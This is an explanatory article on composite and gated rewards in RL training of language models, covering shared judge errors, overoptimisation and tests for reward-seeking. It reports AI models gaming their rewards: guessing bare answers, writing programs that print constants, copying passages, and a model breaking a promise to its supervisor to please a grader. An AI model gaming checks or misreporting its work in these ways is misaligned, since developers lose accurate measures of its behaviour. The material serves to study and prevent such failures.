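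Choosing the easy strategy isn't always reward hacking. Suppose correctness is truly worth w and the easy quality v, with w larger than v. Then choosing the easy strategy is hacking only if ρw > v. If the careful strategy almost never succeeds, a quick answer may be the better choice.

The theorem describes average updates on a single question with three fixed strategies, whereas a real model learns from random groups of answers to many questions. It also doesn't cover MO-GRPO, which normalises each component separately. Li and colleagues calculated that with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO also ends in the easy strategy if η is below 0.18. Above that, the result depends on where training starts.

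### Short answers and fast programs

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on hard mathematics problems. Their models could write up to 512 tokens and earned the easy reward for using fewer than 200. Short correct solutions existed, so a model could earn both rewards. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Reward | Pass@4 | Average tokens | Answers both correct and short |
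|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Separate normalisation (MO-GRPO) | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% |
| Paid only if both correct and short | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gate (TAG) | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

With the equal sum, the model stopped working out the problems and guessed a number instead. When a smaller model trained in the same way had to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, it answered 1 without any working. The correct answer is 4. The guesses still scored higher than the untrained Qwen3-4B, but that baseline is low because most of its answers probably ran out of space.

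Training used a Lagrange multiplier to enforce a constraint that at least half the answers be short. Once the model met this target, the multiplier dropped to zero within about twenty steps and training continued on correctness alone. The model still ended up guessing, even with the incentive for short answers removed.

The rule that paid only for answers both correct and short failed as well, even though it never rewarded a wrong answer. A long correct solution earned nothing, so the model had no reason to keep writing them. The gate proposed by Li and colleagues, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), avoids this by paying for correctness on its own:

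R = c · (1 + λa) / (1 + λ)

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a is the easy reward, and λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. Li and colleagues prove that the careful strategy now wins in their three-strategy model for any positive λ, as long as it sometimes succeeds and η is below 1.

In the experiment, TAG shortened answers by 44% compared with training on correctness alone. Pass@4 fell by 0.053, and accuracy on a single attempt fell from 50.3% to 43.8%. The gate also didn't confine brevity to correct answers. After TAG training, 39% of the answers from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B were short and wrong, even though such answers earned no reward.

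A latency reward had a similar effect in programming. The models earned this easy reward if their program ran in under 60 milliseconds, whether or not it passed the tests.

| Model and reward | Pass@4 | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, correctness only | 0.325 | 359 ms |
| Qwen3-1.7B, equal sum | 0.096 | 12 ms |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TAG | 0.355 | 307 ms |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 0.593 | 486 ms |
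| Qwen3-4B, equal sum | 0.350 | 63 ms |
| Qwen3-4B, TAG | 0.595 | 434 ms |

With the sum, the smaller model sometimes wrote programs that printed a constant without reading their input. In one case, TAG led it to replace a slow nested loop with a single pass through the data. The test set had only 185 problems, so TAG's small leads in pass@4 over correctness alone may be due to chance, but the losses from the sum are much too large to be.

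When Li and colleagues lowered the limit to 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet, the sum reduced pass@4 to 0.108 for the larger model and to zero for the smaller one. With TAG, both models stayed close to their results with correctness alone.

### Why a smaller weight is not enough

The obvious alternative to a gate is to give the easy component less weight. Li and colleagues tested this with a deliberately faulty reward for negative final answers, when the correct answer was negative in only about 5% of the problems. On Qwen3-1.7B, they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% for training on correctness alone. On Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 prevented the collapse in this task but not in the brevity task.

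Lowering the weight on an easy reward component is an unreliable way to limit its influence on hard questions. When every answer in a group is wrong, the correctness reward is the same for all of them, so only the easy component differs between answers. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the weight on that component. NVIDIA's length reward is an example.

Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe weight for the easy reward in their model when no answer can earn both rewards. If the careful strategy succeeds 90% of the time, any weight below the correctness weight is safe. At 30%, it has to stay below about a fifth of the correctness weight, and if the model being trained already favours the easy strategy, even a thousandth of the correctness weight is too much. Training data mixes easy and hard questions, so a single weight would have to be safe for the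 hardest ones. Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights respond to falling accuracy, but they still reward wrong answers for format and length.

### Choosing the component to trust

Developers who use a gate have to choose which component opens it. Li and colleagues call this component the anchor and propose a way to find it automatically. They train a separate copy of the same starting model on each component alone for 300 steps. They then have each copy generate answers and measure the KL divergence per token, which is how much less likely the original model was to generate those answers than the copy. The anchor is the component whose copy diverged least from the original.

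The method assumes that shortcuts are rare before training. The original model almost never answers a mathematics problem with a bare number, so a copy that always does so diverges greatly from it. For Qwen3-4B, training on brevity produced a divergence of 4.18, and training on correctness produced 1.01. The easy component produced the larger divergence in all eight combinations of model and task in the main experiments, by factors of 2.8 to 23. Measuring the divergence on the original model's text worked less well, because that text seldom contains the new shortcut. By that measure, brevity scored 0.15 and correctness 0.68, so the method would have chosen brevity.

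Li and colleagues acknowledge that small movement doesn't prove a component is trustworthy. In the shop example, context recall is the same for every answer in a group, so training on it alone would give every answer an advantage of zero and leave the model unchanged. The method would therefore choose recall as the anchor, and a gate based on recall would reward all three answers. Developers who already know which component measures correctness have little reason to run this test.

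### RedNote's search system

RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, uses a gated reward for the AI answers in its search service. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward into two layers. The bottom-line layer covers requirements the developers consider non-negotiable, including avoiding hallucination, being logically consistent and using the correct format. The behavioural layer covers qualities to improve once those requirements are met, such as using helpful sources, offering varied information and putting the answer first.

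If s₁ to sₘ are the bottom-line scores, each between 0 and 1, and U is the weighted average of the behavioural scores, the reward is

R = B · U, where B = [(s₁ + δ)/(1 + δ) × … × (sₘ + δ)/(1 + δ)]^(1/m)

B is a geometric mean, so a low score on one requirement reduces the whole reward. The constant δ, set to 0.01, keeps a single zero score from making the reward zero.

This gate is softer than the word "non-negotiable" suggests. Wu and colleagues list nine bottom-line criteria. If each enters the formula separately, an answer that completely fails one and fully meets the other eight has B = (0.01/1.01)^(1/9), or about 0.60. With perfect behavioural scores, its reward would be 0.60, higher than that of an answer that meets all nine criteria but averages 0.55 on behaviour. The bottom-line criteria also cover whether claims are true, but whether they answer the question counts only towards the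 behavioural score, so Answer B could meet the criteria and lose only part of that score.

To develop its judges, RedNote had two groups of experts score answers. Only one group saw the judge's reasoning, and senior experts settled disagreements. The resulting judge for false claims agreed with human labels 91.9% of the time, compared with 52.9% for an ordinary trained reward model. Running the reward system took 16 of the 18 machines used in the experiments.

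The table compares the starting model with models trained on a weighted sum and on the gated reward. The same reward system produced these scores.

| Quality | Layer | Starting model | Weighted sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from hallucination | Bottom line | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Basic quality | Bottom line | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Format | Bottom line | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
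| Use of evidence | Behavioural | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Usability | Behavioural | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

Wu and colleagues say that the sum improved behaviour at the expense of the bottom line, but all three bottom-line scores under the sum still ended above the starting model's. The gate helped most with the use of evidence, a behavioural quality. The comparison supports the gated formula, but the sum didn't collapse here as it did in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

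In a live test, each version of the system served 10% of traffic. Compared with the starting model, the gated model increased the share of sessions in which users stayed on the answer for more than five seconds by 1.03%, and it reduced how often users immediately searched again by 2.81%. The drop in repeated searches is the more convincing result, because users may also spend more than five seconds on an answer that is hard to follow. The test didn't include a model trained on the weighted sum, so it measures the benefit of the whole training method and can't isolate the benefit of the gate.

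### Only the correct answer gets paid

Suppose the shop writes a reference for the headphone question stating that opened headphones qualify for store credit but not for a refund. A checker sets c to 1 if an answer agrees with this reference and to 0 if it doesn't. The shop keeps its composite reward but applies a gate:

gated reward = c × (1 + composite reward)

The composite can't fall below −0.10, so adding 1 ensures that a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

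| | Answer A (correct) | Answer B (copied) | Answer C (pleasing, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite reward | 0.6175 | 0.6500 | 0.6450 |
| Correctness c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Gated reward** | **1.6175** | **0** | **0** |
| Advantage without the gate | −1.40 | +0.87 | +0.52 |
| Advantage with the gate | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Training now reinforces the correct answer and discourages the other two. The component weights have no effect on this group, because any weights that give Answer A a positive reward produce the same advantages.

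The weights matter again once a group contains several correct answers. Suppose all the policy's answers are now correct, but half leave out the sentence about the nine remaining days. The shorter answers earn 1.68 because they score higher on faithfulness, and the fuller ones earn 1.6175. GRPO turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1, so training teaches the policy to leave out the useful sentence.

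*CONCUR* (Leng, Si et al., 2026) measured the effect of this problem while training a 4-billion-parameter model on several tasks at once. Each task had a gated length reward, and the reward components were normalised separately. Late in training, 16% of the mathematics groups used for updates contained only correct answers. Removing all the gated rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3.

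The proposed remedy gives all fully correct answers in a group the same score on each gated component, but keeps the difference between correct and wrong answers. Training with it produced higher average scores than seven other methods and than training without the gated rewards. In the shop example, it would protect the sentence about the nine days, but the policy would no longer learn to prefer the faster of two correct answers.

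### When correctness is hard to check

A gate is only as reliable as the signal that opens it. The mathematics experiments had known answers and the programming experiments had tests, but most of the shop's customers ask new questions that have no reference answer. Many of these questions, such as which headphones would suit a long flight, have no single correct answer.

The gate can instead depend on an LLM judge's grade. *LexiHorizon* has a judge grade correctness on a five-step scale and adds its search bonus only if the grade is above zero. But the shop's judge gave 0.80 to both Answer A and the false Answer C. A gate that opened at 0.70 would stop Answer B, but A would receive 1.6175 and C 1.645. Their advantages would be +0.69 and +0.72, so training would reinforce C's false promise slightly more than the correct answer.

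Wrong verdicts do the most damage on hard questions. Suppose, hypothetically, that the policy answers 2% of a set of hard questions correctly, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. About 71% of the answers that pass the gate would then be wrong, and each would receive its full composite reward. The shop could limit training to questions whose answers its employees have verified, but then the policy would not be trained directly on open-ended ones.

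### When almost every answer fails

A gate also provides no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, because all the rewards are zero and so are the advantages, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves. If the policy answers a question correctly 1% of the time, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92% of the time. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that if training includes a KL penalty, only the penalty affects the model in such groups, which can make the model drift or even unlearn.

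An ungated component can still change behaviour when a model almost never succeeds. *RLVP* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on software bugs that it almost never managed to fix. With a reward only for success, the number of productive actions per attempt stayed flat. With a reward for the process, the agent learned to investigate, test and edit more systematically, but it still fixed essentially no bugs. A gate would have blocked this reward, although it isn't clear that the new habits would eventually have led to success.

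Some methods therefore use other rewards only where correctness gives no guidance. VeriGate scores individual reasoning steps when the correctness check can't distinguish the answers. *Plan Before Search* (2026) reverses the usual gate, rewarding a search agent's plan and format only when its answer shares no words with the reference. Such a reward has to stay small, or a well-planned wrong answer could score higher than a partly correct one.

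Verma advises developers to give partial credit, start with easier questions or first train the model on worked examples, so that some answers pass the gate from the beginning. But partial credit has to track correctness closely. If the shop based it on word overlap with its reference answer, the gate would partly open for Answer C, because a false promise of a refund shares many words with the true statement that opened headphones don't qualify for one.

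## Errors the components share, and how to detect them

When there is no reference answer to gate the reward, developers often add more scores, hoping that a bad answer that does well on one will do poorly on the others. This works only to the extent that the scores have different errors.

### How much averaging removes

Suppose K scores all estimate the same quality of an answer. Each has a random error with variance s², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of

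s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If four scores each have error variance s², the error variance of their average is 0.25s² when the errors are independent, but 0.70s² when every pair of errors correlates at 0.6. Adding scores reduces only the part of the error that the scores don't share. At a correlation of 0.6, a thousand scores would still leave a variance of about 0.60s², so no number of them can reduce the variance more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, independent scores would.

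Some real judges correlate about this strongly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) found that four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. The paper measured the judges' errors against another model's scores, so that model's own mistakes may inflate the correlation.

Errors in a composite add up much as they do in such a panel, although the composite's components measure different qualities and have different weights. The variance of the total error includes, for every pair of components, 2wᵢwⱼ times the covariance of their errors. In the shop's formula, the judge and the faithfulness score have the largest weights, so an error they share affects the total most.

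### Why the shop's components err together

Developers often run the judge, the faithfulness checker and the context recall metric on the same language model, with a different prompt for each. If the model misreads a rule about opened goods under one prompt, it may also misread it under the other two.

The three components also depend on the same documents. Suppose the shop stops offering store credit for opened goods but forgets to update its returns page. Answer A is now wrong. The faithfulness checker still accepts the offer of store credit because the page supports it, and a judge that reads the page will probably rate an answer that offers store credit above one that doesn't. If the reference answer comes from the same page, the retrieval also gets a high context recall score. Running each component on a different company's model wouldn't help, since all of them would read the outdated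 page.

Developers might hope to notice such errors when the scores disagree. But disagreement reveals only the errors that the scores don't share. Under the assumptions above, the average squared distance of the K scores from their mean is

s²(1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K

If four scores of the same answer each have error variance s², their expected variance around their average is 0.75s² when the errors are independent and 0.30s² when the errors have a correlation of 0.6. This variance and the error variance of the average always add up to s². So among panels whose members are equally accurate, the panel whose members agree more has the less reliable average.

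Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation using only the scores can detect a shared error. If every score is 0.2 too high for answers that offer store credit, the scores are identical to the accurate scores those answers would get if they were actually 0.2 better. Only evidence from outside the panel, such as the judgment of an employee who knows the current rule, can distinguish the two cases.

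### Evidence for and against combining scores

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a good case for combining two kinds of reward model. The usual kind is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and the other is trained to predict separate ratings for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. A policy may find a bad answer that scores well on overall preference, but it has more difficulty finding one that also scores well on all the separate ratings.

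The researchers tested this on questions from a different source than the reward models' training data. They optimised a 2-billion-parameter model against each reward using best-of-n selection and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from which GRPO was developed. A larger reward model, trained on human preferences, stood in for true quality. Averaging two separately trained reward models worked better than two earlier defences against reward hacking, and true quality rose steadily along with the reward.

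In best-of-n selection, however, this average did worse than the ordinary preference model alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the weaker model in the average, which had few answers with detailed ratings to learn from. Their own method, which trains one shared network to produce both kinds of score, did best in both tests. The preference score from that network worked about as well alone as when averaged with the ratings, so most of the benefit seems to have come from training a better model rather than from adding a second score.

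In other experiments, averaging delayed reward hacking or made it milder but didn't end it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) trained groups of reward models and averaged or otherwise combined their scores. Groups whose members differed from pretraining onwards did better than groups whose members differed only in the final stage of training, and both did better than single models. But the policies still learned to exploit errors that every member shared. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a panel of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single one, but training collapsed in the same way, and the panel's reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

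Afrin and Shihab measured how much a panel of judges improves the choice of answers. They had a very small model write 32 answers to each of 120 test problems in school mathematics, then had every possible panel from a set of five judges pick the best. The average of all five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced overestimation of the chosen answer's quality by 0.107 on a common scale, a much clearer effect than the gain in correct answers.

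The plain average of the judges' scores picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge and 36.7% for a perfect choice among the 32 answers. Five other ways of choosing, including taking the lowest score and relying on the best single judge, weren't measurably better than the average. The answers came from a model that was right only 3% of the time, so the results may not carry over to a stronger one. Still, they suggest that a panel makes the reward less inflated but not much better at finding good answers.

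For the shop, a second source of evidence is therefore more useful than a second model. For example, checking the answer against the order database could catch an error in the returns page that no person or model would notice from the page alone.

### Overoptimisation

The harm done by a shared error depends on how hard the system searches for high scores. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this for learned reward models by tracking quality against the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original, which Li and colleagues call the KL path. True quality typically rises, flattens and then falls, while the reward keeps climbing. The fall is called overoptimisation. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the stronger judge's scores also rose, flattened and then fell.

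In best-of-n selection, a formula gives the distance:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing from 8 answers gives a KL divergence of 1.20, and choosing from 300 gives 4.71. Nearly forty times as many answers increase the divergence only about fourfold, so brute-force selection soon takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues needed 405 answers per question to reach a divergence of 5.

Their experiments also show that true quality can rise when a reward is optimised one way and fall when it is optimised another way. With one of the earlier defences, true quality rose during PPO but fell as n grew in best-of-n selection. The other showed the reverse, though the rise in best-of-n selection was modest. A developer who has tested a composite with best-of-n selection therefore can't assume that it is safe for GRPO. Later work has also measured overoptimisation in methods such as DPO, which train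 on pairs of answers.

Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit on how far the chosen answer's score can exceed its true quality on average. If the average of the scores has no constant bias and its errors follow a bell curve with variance v, the limit is

√(2v ln n)

Suppose four scores each have an error with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 8 answers to choose from, the limit on overstatement is 0.10 if the errors are independent and 0.17 if they correlate at 0.6. With 300 answers, the limits are 0.17 and 0.28. Independent scores therefore allow about as much overstatement with 300 answers as correlated scores do with 8.

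This limit assumes a fixed set of scores whose errors keep the same distribution. Reinforcement learning can violate that assumption by changing the policy until it produces answers unlike any the judges have seen. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, many reward models lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format changes.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

Quality falls as the policy moves away from the original, but penalizing that distance may not be enough to prevent this. In the faithfulness experiments, the penalty kept copying down but did not stop refusals from multiplying. Li and colleagues also cite a 2024 theoretical result by Kwa and colleagues that such a penalty alone fails if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve.

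A short calculation shows why. Take a policy that nearly always answers as the original model would, but with a small probability ε gives an answer whose reward exceeds some very high value t. If the original model gives such answers with probability P(t), the KL divergence between the two is at most

ε ln(1/P(t))

and the average reward rises by about εt or more. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, P(t) is roughly e^(−t²/2), so the divergence is about εt²/2. Each unit of extra reward then costs t/2 units of divergence. The more extreme the answers, the worse the bargain, and the penalty works.

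Now suppose P(t) is 1/t², a heavy tail. The divergence is at most 2ε ln t, which grows much more slowly than the reward. With t = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, the average reward rises by at least 10 and the divergence is at most about 0.018. With t = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.00001, the reward still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is below 0.0003. The average reward can therefore rise by any amount while the policy barely changes. Users gain nothing, because in the second case 99,999 of every 100,000 answers are the same as before and the other one only has a mistakenly high score.

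The shop's formula can't produce this failure, because all its scores run from 0 to 1 and the total can't exceed 0.90. The failure could arise if the shop replaced the judge's grade with the raw output of a reward model, which has no fixed range, or added a ratio whose denominator can approach zero. Capping such a score at a sensible maximum removes the unlimited tail.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also offers some protection, since no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65, however large the reward. But if one answer gets a reward of 1,000, the differences among the other seven have almost no effect on the update, even if one of them is the only correct answer.

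### A procedure for catching it

Developers can look for shared errors before training. They sample a few hundred groups of answers from the untrained policy, score them with the composite and compute the advantages GRPO would assign. Then they check whether high advantages go with habits such as copying, brevity, refusals, flattery or a cheerful goodbye. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using this approach to predict how behaviours would spread. Predictions were more accurate when they combined how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning with the average advantage of the answers that showed it. The method models a behaviour as spreading like a gene, at a rate proportional to that advantage.

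Growth of this kind starts slowly and then accelerates. Suppose a habit appears in 2% of answers and each batch of training multiplies its odds by e^0.01, or about 1.01. After 100 batches it appears in 5% of answers, which is easy to overlook, but after 500 it appears in 75%.

A habit can spread even if no component rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) constructed a simple policy with a trait that the reward didn't include but that correlated with the rewarded quality. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. In the same setting, a trait that appeared in no answers couldn't spread. The check before training therefore works best for habits already visible in the answers, and would easily miss one that appears once in a million.

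Training logs should record each component's average and its spread within groups, as well as the total reward. When accuracy collapsed in the run by Yuan and colleagues, the problem was visible only in the separate curves. The logs should also include quantities that aren't in the reward, such as answer length, the share of copied words, refusals and searches per question, because performance scores can miss shortcuts. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes controlled tests in which models learned shortcuts such as copying text to satisfy automatic metrics. In some cases, the normal performance score held steady or improved as the shortcut spread.

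Perhaps every 20 or 50 training steps, a judge from a different model family than the training judge should grade answers to a fixed set of questions. Neither its scores nor those questions should be used to compute the reward. This judge can still share errors with the training judge, and it has errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different families and found that the judges' scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where a higher score from one judge weakly predicted a lower score from the other.

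The shop therefore also needs people to label some of the answers by comparing them with the rules currently in force. If the labelers only check answers against the retrieved passages, they will repeat the faithfulness checker's mistakes. With these labels, the shop can calculate each component's errors and how strongly those errors correlate across components.

Careless labels would distort that correlation. If an employee rates an answer too low, every component appears to score it too high, just as it would if the components shared an error. If the components' errors were independent with a variance of 0.04 and the labels had errors with a variance of 0.02, the components' errors would appear to correlate at 0.33. Afrin and Shihab correct for this by using two independent labels per answer. The shop would measure one component's errors against the first employee's label and another's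 against the second employee's, so that the labelling mistakes cancel on average.

Developers should also read the answers with the highest rewards. Optimisation selects for errors that raise an answer's reward, so answers with these errors gather at the top of the ranking. In the headphone example, the top answer is the copied passage about bank transfers, and anyone who reads it next to the question can see what is wrong. A random sample also helps estimate how common a fault is. If 5% of answers have the fault, a random sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of including at least one.

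### How many questions a test needs

A small test set can make a serious decline look like chance, or chance look like a decline. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Questions | Margin near 50% |
|---|---|
| 36 | ±16 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

With 36 questions, a score of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy from 34% to 66%. A set this small also can't rule out rare faults. If none of the 36 answers contains a false promise, the true rate of such promises could still be as high as 8%.

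Comparing two versions of a model takes more questions than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 45%, the shop would need about 1,560 questions for each version if the two answered different questions. If both versions answer the same questions and their results differ on only 15% of them, about 470 are enough, so reusing questions is worthwhile for tracking a run. But if the shop also uses these scores to decide when to stop training, it needs a fresh set for the final test.

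When the held-out scores fall while the reward rises, developers should repair the reward and resume training from a checkpoint saved before the decline, rather than from the latest one. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove once a model had learned them.

### Whether gaming one reward spreads to other tasks

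A policy that copies passages may have learned only that copying raises its score, or it may have learned a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing that. In the second case, fixing the faithfulness score would just lead the policy to search for another weakness to exploit.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for reward-seeking, a model's general habit of doing what it believes the grader prefers. The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents say that the grader prefers one of two equivalent ways of writing code and that users prefer the other. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy writes code the way its documents say the grader likes, the model is following the grader rather than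 the users. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader, on average across 14 coding tests. When the documents described a conflict between users and the leadership, with no grader involved, the preferences changed comparatively little over the run.

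In a further test, the model had promised its supervisor something and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

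These results all come from coding tasks, and they don't hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Olmo 3, comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the result for o3, but it does show that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a reward-seeker.

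The variety of the training might explain the difference. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a run has 1,000 batches split among 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind is reinforced in about 10 batches, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced in all 1,000. The hypothesis comes from a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduced a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training, which should help researchers test such explanations.

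This complicates the usual advice to train on varied data. Varied data makes it harder for a policy to rely on a trick that works for one kind of question, but it may make the general habit earn more reward.

The most worrying possibility is that a model that learns to cheat on its reward also starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. Anthropic reported this in November 2025. According to its summary, quoted in *When 'Successful' Safety Evaluations Become the Trap*, all its measures of misalignment rose sharply when the model learned to hack its reward, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those other ways. Højmark and colleagues mention a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, which narrows the gap between what developers intend and what training rewards, but they add that it can still have undesirable side effects.

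A later Anthropic study suggests that the spread has limits. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that in August 2026 Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated on many other graded tasks, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary model on requests that had nothing to do with grading, such as a user asking for help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to misbehave on those requests too by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

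None of these studies trained a model on a composite reward for RAG, so it is unknown whether a support assistant that learns to copy passages becomes a reward-seeker. The shop could find out by adapting Højmark and colleagues' test. One copy of the assistant would receive documents saying that the grader prefers short answers and customers prefer detailed ones, and another copy would receive documents saying the opposite. Matching the scale of the original experiment would take about 9,200 documents per copy.
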